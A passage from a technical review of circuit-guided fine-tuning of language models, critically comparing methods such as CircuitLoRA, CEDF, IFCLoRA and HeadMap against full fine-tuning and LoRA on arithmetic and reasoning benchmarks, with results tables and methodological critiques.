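Here n is the number of steps between checkpoints and S₀ is the number of edges in the first circuit. If that circuit has 1,000 edges and 200 changes occur at each step, the rate is 20%. The same formula gives a rate for nodes (heads and MLPs). On three tasks, edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. Edges also changed more than nodes under full fine-tuning and in two larger models. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning forms a new circuit mainly by reorganising the connections, whereas earlier studies had found circuits that only gained components.

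The ratio is weaker evidence than it looks. The formula adds up changes between neighbouring checkpoints, so an edge that drops out and later returns counts twice, even though the final circuit is the same as the first. It therefore measures total change during training, which can be large even if the final circuit is close to the original.

Edges will also tend to change more than nodes because each node has many edges. If five new edges replace five of a head's ten edges in the circuit, that counts as ten edge changes (five removed and five added) but no node change, because the head is still in the circuit. Even random errors in the scores would produce some gap between edge and node changes. Running EAP-IG twice on the same checkpoint with different examples and counting the differences would show how large that gap is, but Wang and colleagues don't report such a baseline.

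The 5% cut-off adds another problem. It keeps a fixed share of edges, so whether an edge makes the list depends on the scores of all the others. If training only doubled the output of a few heads, their edges would rise in the ranking and push others off the list, even if the displaced edges carried exactly what they did before. Strengthening alone could therefore look like rewiring. Wang and colleagues chose 5% because their tasks were harder than those in earlier work, where 1% or 2% of edges had been enough for good faithfulness. They do not show whether the two-to-three ratio holds at 2% or 10%.

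They checked that the circuits were not just noise by altering between 10% and 90% of the examples, searching again, and measuring how many edges the old and new circuits shared. Circuits in the pretrained and fine-tuned models were more stable than those in a model with random weights. This comparison is weak evidence, but the edge changes do seem to be somewhat informative, since giving larger LoRA matrices to the layers where they cluster worked better than choosing layers at random.

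A deeper problem is that the circuit found before fine-tuning may not do arithmetic. Its faithfulness was above 70% on every range of addition and subtraction, even within 500, where the model got only 9.9% right. A circuit can be faithful to a model this inaccurate without adding or subtracting. The corrupted prompts swapped plus and minus, so EAP-IG searched for edges that respond to the operation. A model that has learned only that plus tends to give bigger numbers than minus would also have such edges.

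The first circuit may therefore produce plausible guesses while the last one computes sums. If so, comparing them cannot show how an addition mechanism changed, because the model may barely have had one before training. Settling this would require testing what information the heads carry before and after training, as Prakash and colleagues did for objects and positions in the boxes task. The comparison does show where the circuits changed. Most added nodes were in the middle and later layers, most added and removed edges were in the middle layers, and the early layers changed very little.

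### What reasoning training adds

Researchers have recently studied the same question in reasoning models, which write out long solutions before answering. Developers train these models in two main ways. Distillation is a form of supervised fine-tuning in which the model learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions, and training reinforces those that earn a reward, for example by reaching the right answer. A common version, GRPO, scores several attempts at each problem relative to one another.

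*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) used EAP-IG to look for attention heads that join the circuit during fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning of a small mathematics model added many heads. About half of them appeared in the first 100 steps, and most stayed. GRPO on the same problems added few heads, which joined and left the circuit as the reward fluctuated. In a small Llama model, however, GRPO also added many heads, perhaps because that model started out weaker at mathematics.

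Probably not all of these are reasoning heads. Park and colleagues found them by contrasting how the two kinds of model begin an answer. A reasoning model might open with "Okay, so I have this problem" and the original model with "To determine the". A head that distinguishes these openings could be responsible for the answer's style and have little to do with solving the problem.

The knockout results are inconclusive. Disabling the new heads in a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters lowered its score on a 2024 competition from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem out of 30. Disabling them in the 7-billion-parameter version raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%, a difference of four problems. When about ten of the heads added by supervised fine-tuning were disabled, scores fell sharply on every benchmark, often to nearly zero. But disabling heads from a trivia circuit also cut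 the smaller distilled model's scores to zero, so a collapse may only mean that a model needs those heads for everything it writes.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild the reasoning model from the original one instead of searching for new parts. They sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's solutions into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each type, they trained a vector that pushes the original model towards that behaviour when added to its residual stream. The original model then wrote the solution, and wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's internal state determined which vector to add.

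This closed an average of 76% of the gap between the original and the reasoning model for four models trained by reinforcement learning, but only about 8% for four distilled models. (The paper's figure of 11% matches the average with a fifth model included, which had both kinds of training.) Adding a randomly chosen type of vector closed only 20% to 28% of the gap, and random directions made the original model worse.

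Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation installs new ones. Part of their argument is that models of the same size perform about equally well after either kind of training. That isn't true of the small ones. At 1.5 billion parameters, the distilled model scored 93% on a set of mathematics problems and the other 59%, and they started from different base models. The fair comparison is at 32 billion, where both started from the same model at 61%:

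| 32 billion parameters | Reasoning model | Original model with added vectors | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 95.8% | 81.8% | 60% |
| Distillation | 97.5% | 66.4% | 15% |

The difference is still large. Venhoff and colleagues accept that their vectors may be bad at capturing what distillation changes. The method also needs the reasoning model running alongside to choose when to apply the vectors, and it does not locate the components that make this choice, which are the important ones for circuit fine-tuning. If the model can already check a result and only has to learn when to do so, training the components that do the checking may not teach it that.

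### How much of the model reinforcement learning changes

One can also measure how many weights changed, without identifying a circuit. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after training. Reinforcement learning had changed only 5% to 30% of the weights, while supervised fine-tuning had changed 85% to 94%. They then repeated two training runs from the start, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The resulting models were almost identical to the fully trained ones and scored slightly higher, for example 72.2% instead of 69.8% on mathematics problems.

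Training this kind of subnetwork differs from circuit fine-tuning because the subnetwork consists of individual weights scattered across nearly every matrix in the model. If training changes a fifth of the weights in every head, a method that freezes whole heads would block most of the update. Mukherjee and colleagues also had to complete the full training before they knew which weights to select. They did find that runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance.

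The count of changed weights depends on rounding. Developers usually store these models in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that updates smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size disappear. Reinforcement learning uses low learning rates, so many of its updates are that small. Mukherjee and colleagues also treated any difference up to 0.00001 as no change, which would hide a 10% change in a weight of 0.0001.

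Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, recounted the unchanged weights with a test suited to the number format. They found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, against 0.6% to 19% after supervised fine-tuning. When they raised the learning rate, most of the weights that had appeared unchanged did change. They still think the pattern reflects a real effect, because separate runs from the same model tend to change the same regions of each matrix. In the query matrices of one layer, the weights that both of two runs changed made up 58% of those that either run changed, compared with 43% expected by chance. In *Sparsity Curse* (2026), the share of unchanged weights fell as training went on, and models trained by reinforcement learning did not converge on shared directions of change, whereas supervised models did. These results suggest that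 reinforcement learning makes smaller changes than supervised fine-tuning, and makes them in partly predictable places, but they don't support the idea that a small, fixed set of weights does the learning.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions the model had written itself left 91% of its weights unchanged. DPO, which trains on preferred and rejected answers and which they class as reinforcement learning, left only about 7% unchanged when the answers were unlike the model's own. The number of weights that change seems to depend on how far the training text is from what the model would have written anyway. This also fits the results of Venhoff and colleagues, since distillation trains a model on another model's writing.

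### Four different claims

The claim that fine-tuning strengthens an existing circuit may mean that the fine-tuned model uses the same components, that those components have the same connections, that they do the same job, or that the model's output favors the right answer more strongly. These claims need separate evidence because each can be true when another is false.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Case where it comes apart from another claim |
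|---|---|---|
| Same components | The original heads and MLPs, left active alone, still account for the new performance | Trained on wrong names, GPT-2 small used largely the same heads to give the opposite answer |
| Same connections | The same edges stay important at several cut-offs, beyond the variation between repeated searches | In Pythia, the list of top edges changed more than the list of nodes |
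| Same function | Patching shows that each component carries the same information as before | The letter-counting model still counted a's, but its final answer was now the number of b's |
| Stronger output | The score or the logit difference rises | GPT-2 small became far more confident about names it already got right |

Circuit fine-tuning doesn't need all four. It can work even if components change their function, because a trained head can learn a new one. It can also work with new connections. An edge's importance changes when one component changes what it writes or another changes what it reads, so training can alter the connections within a circuit while the rest of the model stays frozen. On this reading, the finding that edges change more than nodes is less of a problem for the method than Wang and colleagues' description of a new circuit suggests.

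Circuit-guided fine-tuning requires selecting the right components before training starts. Measuring faithfulness on the original model cannot guarantee this, because it shows which components produce the model's current answers, including its wrong answers.

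## Can tuning a few arithmetic heads match tuning the whole model?

In the first prominent test of circuit fine-tuning, in 2024, Zhang and colleagues trained 32 of Llama 2 7B's 1,024 attention heads on mathematics. The model did better on most maths tests than it did after full fine-tuning, and its general knowledge barely changed. But other researchers have got much higher scores by fully fine-tuning the same model, which weakens the comparison.

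### How they chose the heads

Zhang and colleagues generated 10,000 addition sentences from templates, some of them bare sums and others about apples or the length of a war. They kept the sentences that the model completed correctly and scored each head by path patching. Patching one head in layer 12 lowered the logit of the right answer by 14%. They called a head "key" if its effect was above 5%. Fewer than 5% of heads had a notable effect, and most of these were in layers 12 to 17. Addition and subtraction relied on nearly the same heads, while multiplication and division involved more heads.

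At the last word of the sentence, some key heads attend mostly to the two numbers. Others attend to the operator, whether it is a symbol or a word such as "plus". So the heads seem to collect the numbers and the operator, and the MLPs in later layers do the calculation.

To follow that calculation, the researchers used the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits. It has one vector for each token, including each number, so they could measure how closely an MLP's input or output points towards a given number. Up to layer 12, the MLPs' input at the last word has almost no similarity to the vectors for the numbers in the sum. The similarity rises sharply between layers 12 and 17, where the key heads are, and then falls. From layer 17 onwards, the MLPs push the stream towards the right answer and away from other numbers.

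For "4 + 3 =", the number most similar to the MLP output is 3 at layer 17, 4 at layer 19, 6 at layer 20, 1 at layer 21, and 7 at several later layers. At layer 23, 6 and 8 also score highly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model first finds the rough size of the answer and then narrows it down. But this is only one sum, and similarity doesn't show that one layer's result leads to the next.

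The knockout test gives stronger evidence about the heads. When the researchers disabled heads one after another, starting with the most important, accuracy fell by around 70%. When they disabled heads in random order, it changed by less than 2%. Disabling the key heads also cut accuracy on SVAMP, a set of short word problems, from 34.7% to 11.8%. Accuracy on humanities questions fell only from 42.9% to 42.6%, so the model could still handle language.

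The model also uses other heads for harder problems. Zhang and colleagues repeated the search on GSM8K, a benchmark of multi-step school word problems, and 6 of the top 10 heads were the same as before. Disabling the other 4 cut GSM8K accuracy by 26% but hardly affected accuracy on simple sums. These 4 attend mainly to ordinary text, such as "GB" in a question about a USB drive. A search based on simple sums can therefore miss heads that matter for word problems.

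It can also overlook heads that work earlier in the sentence. Path patching left out effects that pass through other heads, so a head that prepares information for another head would score close to zero.

### Training 32 heads

Zhang and colleagues trained for two passes over the combined training sets of four maths datasets. They updated all four matrices of each of the 32 highest-ranked heads. Full fine-tuning used the same data, learning rate and batch size (the number of examples per update).

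They also multiplied the gradients by H/h, where H is the number of heads in a layer and h is the number being trained. If 2 of a layer's 32 heads are trained, their gradients become 16 times larger. The paper's pseudocode shows plain gradient descent, where this also makes each step 16 times larger. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, adjusts for gradient size and would cancel nearly all of the effect. The paper doesn't name its optimiser, so it is unclear whether the two methods trained at the same effective rate.

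GSM8K is the hardest of the four sets of maths problems. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, and CSQA is another general question-answering test. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | 7B, untrained | 7B, full | 7B, 32 heads | 13B, untrained | 13B, full | 13B, 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.6 | 24.6 | 27.4 | 28.7 | 44.6 | 46.3 |
| AddSub | 30.5 | 53.7 | 50.6 | 33.7 | 62.2 | 61.1 |
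| SingleEq | 65.4 | 68.2 | 69.7 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 82.2 |
| SVAMP | 34.7 | 50.3 | 55.8 | 45.7 | 62.8 | 66.6 |
| MMLU | 46.0 | 40.5 | 46.4 | 54.8 | 50.2 | 55.0 |
| CSQA | 59.8 | 54.0 | 59.6 | 67.3 | 62.0 | 67.2 |

Training 32 heads beat full fine-tuning on three of the four maths tests in both models, while full fine-tuning did better on AddSub. Averaged over the four tests, the 7B model gained 14.6 points from training the heads and 12.9 from full fine-tuning. The difference in forgetting is clearer, as the smaller model lost 5.5 points on MMLU after full fine-tuning but gained 0.4 after training the heads. Training the heads was also more than three times as fast.

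It is not obvious why training these heads helps so much. Zhang and colleagues say the MLPs do the calculating, and the model was already good at simple sums. The heads may have learned to pick the right numbers out of a word problem. Some of the gain may also come from learning how to set out an answer, since the model scored only 30.5% on AddSub before fine-tuning, even though AddSub needs only addition and subtraction.

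The researchers also varied how much of the 7B model they trained:

| What they trained | Parameters | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 heads | 17 million | 25.4 | 45.1 |
| 16 heads | 33 million | 26.5 | 45.8 |
| 32 heads | 67 million | 27.4 | 46.4 |
| 64 heads | 134 million | 27.3 | 45.5 |
| 32 heads and 3 MLP layers | 473 million | 28.0 | 45.2 |
| 32 heads and 6 MLP layers | 879 million | 28.2 | 44.9 |
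| 32 heads and all MLP layers | 4.4 billion | 29.2 | 43.9 |
| Everything | 6.7 billion | 24.6 | 40.5 |

Tuning only 8 heads beat full fine-tuning on GSM8K. It also hurt MMLU performance slightly more than tuning 32 heads did, even though it changed far fewer weights, so MMLU differences of about a point are probably noise, including the 0.4-point gain.

The last two rows are the most surprising. Training the 32 heads together with every MLP layer changes about two thirds of the model, yet it gave the best GSM8K score. Also training nearly everything else, mainly the other 992 heads, lowered GSM8K by 4.6 points and MMLU by 3.4. Either training those heads does harm, or something was wrong with the full fine-tuning run. Adding 4.3 billion parameters should not have improved the maths if the method works because it trains so few.

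### Was the full fine-tuning any good?

Results from other groups suggest that the full fine-tuning was poor. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, fine-tuned the same Llama 2 models on GSM8K with the same learning rate and batch size, but for three passes instead of two. Two papers on training compressed models, *LoftQ* (2023) and *LoQT* (2024), report GSM8K scores for ordinary LoRA, which Zhang and colleagues did not test.

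| Training | GSM8K, 7B | GSM8K, 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 | 28.7 |
| 32 heads, Zhang and colleagues | 27.4 | 46.3 |
| Full, Zhang and colleagues | 24.6 | 44.6 |
| Full, Yuan and colleagues | 41.6 | 50.0 |
| LoRA, *LoftQ* | 36.9 | 43.1 |
| LoRA, *LoQT* | 41.7 | 51.3 |

These experiments differ in their training data and other settings, so small gaps mean little, but the gaps for the 7B model are large. Yuan and colleagues' full fine-tuning scored 14 points higher than training only the 32 heads, and LoRA scored 10 to 14 points higher. The 13B results are closer, and training the 32 heads beat one of the two LoRA scores. So training the 32 heads matched one particular full fine-tuning run, but on GSM8K it falls well short of what Llama 2 7B can reach.

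The shared learning rate is another problem. In *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), rank-8 LoRA on Llama 2 7B scored 16.1% on mathematics at a rate of 0.00002, which Zhang and colleagues used, and 32.8% at a rate 100 times higher with the same batch size. If Zhang and colleagues had included LoRA at their own rate, it would probably have looked much worse than it is. The heads, which scored 27.4%, might also do better at another rate.

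Forgetting also depends on these settings. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba to use software tools. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, the model scored 1 point lower on the new task but kept 9 more points on a set of general tests. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found that a smaller learning rate can greatly reduce the damage. Some of the 5.5-point loss on MMLU might therefore have been avoidable without freezing anything.

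LoRA might have avoided some of the loss too. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compared it with full fine-tuning on Llama 2 7B and found that LoRA generally forgot less. But when the training data was maths problems with solutions, full fine-tuning balanced learning and forgetting better. Since LoRA can also limit forgetting, good retention alone is not evidence that Zhang and colleagues found the right heads.

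The paper reports knocking out random heads but not training them, so it is unclear whether the key heads were better to train than randomly chosen ones.

In *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026) compared applying LoRA to selected layers, rather than heads, with applying it to every layer. They scored each layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B by setting its attention or MLP output to zero and measuring how much the probability of the model's preferred next token changed. Then they applied LoRA to the 8 highest-scoring layers out of 28. At rank 32, this averaged 47.8% on three maths tests, compared with 45.5% for LoRA on every layer. LoRA+, a variant that uses different learning rates for LoRA's two matrices, reached 47.3% on every layer, so changing the learning rates brought most of the improvement that choosing layers did.

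The GSM8K scores from 2024 are now outdated. In *AQLoRA* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the same size as Llama 2 7B, scored 84.8% with ordinary LoRA.

### Setting learning rates by causal effect

In *Memory or Reasoning?*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) extended the idea by giving each component its own learning rate. They studied expressions with several operations, such as (5 − 3) + 4, which the model has to answer without writing out any steps.

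Li and colleagues first used EAP-IG to find the important connections in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, scoring each connection separately at every token. The top 1% of connections preserved about 85% of the model's performance. Some of the heads they found, which they call late heads, carry numbers to the last token, as Zhang and colleagues' key heads do. Early heads work inside the expression, for example by linking a multiplication sign to the numbers on either side of it. Zhang and colleagues' search would miss heads like these. Disabling early heads generally made it harder to recover the numbers from the residual stream.

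To see when the model computes each part of an expression, the researchers copied the residual stream from one layer into a run on "0 + (0 − 0) =" and checked which number the model produced. For expressions of the form (a − b) + (c − d), the results of the two brackets appeared mainly around layer 33, and the final answer around layer 36. They could recover the final answer in 81% of cases, but only 26% when they disabled the 32 late heads that mattered most to the MLP in layer 33, which also made the brackets' results harder to recover. Disabling the 32 heads that mattered most to the MLP in layer 36 left the brackets' results intact but reduced recovery of the final answer to 21%. For this kind of expression, the model apparently works out the brackets first and then uses the results.

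Their training method, Causal Effect Driven Fine-tuning (CEDF), gives component g the learning rate

lr(g) = lr₀ × (s(g) − s_min) / (s_max − s_min)

where lr₀ is the rate that full fine-tuning would use, s(g) is the component's causal effect, and s_min and s_max are the lowest and highest effects in the model. The component with the highest score trains at the full rate, one halfway between the extremes trains at half the rate, and the one with the lowest score does not train at all. This avoids having to decide where a circuit ends. It also means that no component trains faster than it would in full fine-tuning, and most train more slowly.

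Many heads in the last layers have negative scores. If CEDF's formula uses these signed scores, components with no effect still train at a modest rate, while those that most hurt the answer hardly change.

### Generalization to longer expressions

Li and colleagues trained small models on about 10,700 expressions with two or three operations, then tested them on expressions with four to seven. All the numbers were single digits, including the answers, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time. Training lasted for ten passes, and the scores are averages of three runs. The paper's main results match those that its appendix gives for Qwen2.5-1.5B at a base rate of 0.00005:

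| Training | 4 operations | 5 operations | 6 operations | 7 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 29% | 18% | 15% |
| Full fine-tuning | 77% | 52% | 30% | 22% |
| Key heads only, as in Zhang and colleagues | 82% | 55% | 32% | 24% |
| CEDF | 86% | 64% | 45% | 33% |

After CEDF, the model handled six operations as well as it had handled four before. Full fine-tuning extended its range by only about one operation. Accuracy still fell steeply under every method as problems got longer. One possible reason is that the model works out intermediate results in successive layers and can run out of layers.

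The advantage on the longest expressions was much smaller in the other models. The appendix compares full fine-tuning with CEDF in five models, and varies the base rate for one of them:

| Model | Base rate | 4 operations, full | 4 operations, CEDF | 7 operations, full | 7 operations, CEDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.00005 | 76% | 80% | 22% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.00001 | 73% | 82% | 25% | 26% |
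| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.00005 | 77% | 86% | 22% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.0001 | 12% | 69% | 11% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.00005 | 83% | 87% | 25% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.00005 | 71% | 78% | 21% | 26% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.00005 | 74% | 93% | 26% | 29% |

CEDF beat full fine-tuning in every comparison, which is good evidence that it works better for this task. But with seven operations, its lead was 11 points only in the model and setting used for the main results. The lead was 3 to 5 points in the other four models, and 1 point in the main model at the lowest learning rate. CEDF's score on the longest expressions ranged from 24% to 33% as the learning rate changed, although the paper calls the method insensitive to it.

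At the highest learning rate, full fine-tuning scored close to guessing, while CEDF still worked. This is consistent with CEDF protecting the model mainly by slowing most of the training down. But uneven learning rates appear to help more than lowering the rate uniformly, since full fine-tuning at a fifth of the rate scored 73% on four operations, well below CEDF's 86%.

Li and colleagues conclude that the components they identified are the ones that determine whether a model can do arithmetic robustly instead of memorising expressions. Their experiment can't establish this because it had no random control, such as a run with the same learning rates shuffled among the components. If the shuffled version had generalised just as well, the causal scores would have contributed nothing. They also did not test LoRA.

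The evidence comparing CEDF with Zhang and colleagues' approach is even weaker. Li and colleagues report the comparison for only one model at one learning rate, and they do not say how many heads they trained. On the longest expressions, training only key heads beat full fine-tuning by 2 points. CEDF scored another 9 points higher, but it also trains the MLPs and the early heads, and either could account for the difference.

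## Is freezing everything outside the circuit the best way to use it?

CEDF uses graded learning rates instead of freezing everything outside the circuit, so a component can still learn if the search underestimates its importance. Several other designs also can update the whole model and use the circuit only to decide which parts can change most. Another design freezes even the circuit's heads and trains new connections from them.

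### More capacity where the circuit changes

Wang and colleagues, who had found that edges changed more than nodes when Pythia-1.4B learned arithmetic, built a method called CircuitLoRA on that result. It has five steps:

1. Find the circuit in the original model with EAP-IG.
2. Fine-tune the model on the task and find the circuit again.
3. Compare the edges of the two circuits and add up the differences in each layer.
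4. Take the five layers with the largest totals, out of 24, as the critical layers.
5. Go back to the original model and train it with LoRA, using rank 32 in the critical layers and rank 8 in the others.

Every layer can still learn, but a higher rank lets the critical layers change in more ways. The control, RandomLoRA, gives the higher rank to five randomly chosen layers, so it trains the same number of parameters. The tasks include continuing number sequences, finding least common multiples (LCM) and evaluating linear functions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

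| Training | Parameters trained | Add and subtract within 300 | Multiply and divide | Sequences | LCM | Functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 18.3 | 39.8 | 15.7 | 18.8 | 32.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 79.2 | 95.8 | 91.5 | 91.4 | 100.0 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.88% | 78.4 | 95.5 | 83.4 | 91.2 | 97.3 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 1.75% | 80.5 | 96.3 | 92.7 | 92.8 | 98.6 |
| RandomLoRA | 0.72% | 77.5 | 95.5 | 81.7 | 90.4 | 97.7 |
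| CircuitLoRA | 0.72% | 82.7 | 96.0 | 92.2 | 92.6 | 99.4 |

CircuitLoRA beat the random control on all five tasks, by 10.5 points on sequences but only half a point on multiplication and division. It did about as well as rank-32 LoRA while training less than half as many parameters. It also beat the control on addition and subtraction in four other number ranges, by 1.2 points within 100 and 6.9 points within 500.

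Learning rates may explain part of this advantage. CircuitLoRA trained its critical layers at a rate that varied by task and its other layers at 0.0003. The critical layers' rate was 0.0006 for sequences, where CircuitLoRA had its largest lead over the control, and 0.0002 for multiplication and division, where it had its smallest. The other three tasks had rates and leads in between. The paper doesn't give RandomLoRA's rates. If RandomLoRA's five high-rank layers trained at 0.0003, the comparison tests the learning rate as well as the choice of layers.

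The scores may also be noisier than they look. The paper describes them as averages of five runs, but every score corresponds to a whole number of correct answers on the test set. Five-run averages would rarely all come out that way, so these may be single runs. The half-point lead on multiplication and division is a difference of two correct answers out of 400.

With ranks of 32 and 64 instead of 8 and 32, the lead over random layers on sequences shrank from 10.5 points to 2.5. The choice of layers seems to matter most when the ranks are low. The paper reports that this larger version trains 1.42% of the parameters, less than rank-32 LoRA, but that can't be right if every layer has a rank of at least 32. The true figure would be about 2.1%, so the larger version probably doesn't train fewer parameters than rank-32 LoRA.

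CircuitLoRA's biggest practical problem is that it needs a finished fine-tuning run to choose the critical layers, so the user already has a fine-tuned model before the second run begins. The second run is worthwhile if a few extra points justify the additional training, or if the same layers are useful for other tasks.

### Merging circuits for two-step sums

Wang and colleagues tested whether circuits could be reused on two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45. Pythia-1.4B originally got 0.9% of these right. They merged the circuit for addition and subtraction with the one for multiplication and division, and used the merged circuit to choose the critical layers. This scored 65.5%, compared with 67.2% when the layers came from the two-step task's own circuit and 62.3% when they were chosen at random. Rank-32 LoRA scored 64.7%.

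The merged circuit therefore lost only 1.7 points and did not need a preliminary fine-tuning run on the two-step task. Merging saves work only when someone has already found the circuits for the simpler tasks. The merged circuit beat random layers by 3.2 points, but random layers also beat rank-16 LoRA by 1.2 points with fewer parameters, so small differences here are hard to interpret.

Wang and colleagues also found that the merged circuit and the two-step circuit shared 69 of their 100 highest-scoring edges, while the circuits for the two simpler tasks shared 51 with each other. They conclude that the circuit for a combined task is roughly the union of the circuits for its parts.

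But their search could easily have missed the first step of the calculation. In their examples, the corrupted version of (43 − 7) × 21 is (43 − 7) × 88. Both contain the same subtraction, so a component that only works out 43 − 7 gets a score of zero. The "two-step" circuit may mostly handle the multiplication. A better check would compare the two-step circuit with the multiplication circuit alone, to see whether adding the subtraction circuit improves the match.

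### Predicting where the circuit will be

To avoid the full preliminary run, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, try to predict which components will matter after fine-tuning. They first do a tiny trial run, with one pass over 1% of the training data at 1% of the normal learning rate. They then assume that the rest of training will continue in roughly the same direction, and estimate each component's future score as

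future score ≈ current score + ½ [S(θ) + S(θ + KΔθ)] · KΔθ

Here θ stands for the model's weights and Δθ for the small change made by the trial run. The current score is a gradient-based estimate of the effect of patching the component, and S is how quickly that score changes as the weights change. K scales the small change up to roughly the size of the change from a full fine-tuning run. Since nobody knows the right K in advance, the method averages the results for ten values.

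They score each weight matrix separately, treating each attention head's matrices as separate ones, and give each a LoRA rank between 1 and 32, with an average of 8. To see what the prediction adds, they kept the same set of ranks and changed how they assigned them. These are their results for Mistral-7B, in percent:

| How they assigned the ranks | Logic | Language understanding | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
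| At random | 99.6 | 96.9 | 76.4 |
| By scores in the original model | 99.8 | 96.3 | 83.5 |
| By scores after the trial run | 100.0 | 96.2 | 99.6 |
| By predicted future scores | 100.0 | 97.6 | 100.0 |

On logic and language understanding, the choice hardly mattered. On arithmetic, using scores from the original model beat random assignment by 7 points, and using scores from after the trial run beat it by 23. This supports the worry that a circuit found in a model that is bad at a task is a poor guide to training, and suggests that a very small amount of training can make it a much better one.

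The prediction added only 0.4 points to the trial run's result on arithmetic. It helped more on harder sums, with up to seven digits or six steps, where the performance of the two simpler methods dropped sharply.

Chen and colleagues also tested CircuitLoRA on Mistral-7B, where it scored 98.6% on arithmetic, no better than the version that used only the trial run. But the paper has some inconsistencies. In its main results, the prediction method scores 87.6% on language understanding, exactly ten points below the figure in the table above. The paper also lists two arithmetic scores for full fine-tuning, 15.7% and 71.8%, so that baseline is hard to use.

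### Setting ranks without any training

*IFCLoRA* (Zhang, Liu and Cheng, 2026) skips the trial run and sets the ranks from the original model. The method sets the output of one query, key, value or output matrix to zero and measures how much the outputs of the next 15 such matrices change. Repeating this for these matrices in every layer, on 128 examples, gives a map of which ones influence which. A matrix scores highly if it lies on strong routes from the start of the model to the end, and the method then adjusts the score using gradients. The final ranks range from 2 to 32, again with an average of 8.

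The control shuffled the ranks among the matrices. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, after training on a separate set of mathematics problems. The last IFCLoRA row shows results for a version that also uses the measured changes to choose the starting values of the LoRA matrices.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 everywhere | 42.1 | 67.8 |
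| IFCLoRA's ranks, shuffled | 46.4 | 68.8 |
| IFCLoRA's ranks | 51.7 | 71.1 |
| IFCLoRA's ranks and starting values | 55.6 | 72.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 59.2 | 73.7 |

Shuffling the ranks among the matrices lowered the score by 5.3 points in Llama 2 7B and 2.3 in Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama 2 result is especially useful because all four kinds of matrix are the same size in that model, so shuffling didn't change the number of trainable parameters, as it did in Llama 3.1. This is better evidence that placement matters than CircuitLoRA's comparison, although it comes from only three runs per method on one benchmark.

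Shuffled ranks also beat equal ranks, by 4.3 points in Llama 2. Nearly half of the gain from IFCLoRA's ranks therefore did not depend on where the ranks were assigned. Researchers who compared circuit-based ranks only with ordinary LoRA would wrongly attribute the whole gain to the circuit.

GoRA, a simpler method, came close to IFCLoRA. It chooses ranks and starting values from gradients without mapping influence between matrices, and it scored 54.2% and 72.2% on the two models, 1.4 and 0.3 points behind IFCLoRA. AdaLoRA, also simpler, adjusts the ranks during training, so it doesn't have to identify the right places in advance. It scored 50.7% and 70.6%, better than ordinary LoRA but below both methods that set ranks beforehand.

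### New connections from important heads

Another way to use a circuit is to leave its heads unchanged and amplify or redirect their outputs. *HeadMap* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this for questions about everyday reasoning, such as what someone is likely to do next.

They first had to find the heads. In Llama 2 7B, disabling any single head did little damage. When they ranked heads by this test and disabled the top eight in each layer, the effect grew little after about the fifth layer. Their explanation is that a head can look important merely because it reinforces something an earlier head supplied, so disabling it changes little once the earlier head is gone.

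The search therefore works through the layers in order. In the first layer, it disables each head in turn and selects the eight whose removal increases the loss most. It keeps those eight disabled while it tests the second layer, and so on. This selects 256 of the model's 1,024 heads, using 64 examples that the model already answers correctly. Disabling the selected heads raised the loss much more than disabling random heads or the heads from the simpler ranking.

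HeadMap then adds two small linear maps to each layer. The first compresses the combined output of the eight selected heads into 32 numbers, and the second expands these into a vector the size of the residual stream:

new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output + Up(Down(h₁, …, h₈))

Only Up and Down are trained. They make up 0.08% of the model's parameters, about a twelfth as many as the LoRA set-up in the comparison trains. In a second version, the maps add to the attention layer's output, so the MLP in the same layer can use the result. This is much the same as applying LoRA to the selected heads' output matrices. It can change what those heads add to the residual stream, but within that layer it cannot change which positions they attend to or what information they take from them.

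The table gives average accuracy on eight datasets, in percent, for the second version:

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 76.4 | 84.8 |
| HeadMap, random heads | 75.2 | 84.7 |
| HeadMap, selected heads | 76.8 | 85.7 |
| HeadMap and LoRA together | 77.8 | 86.5 |

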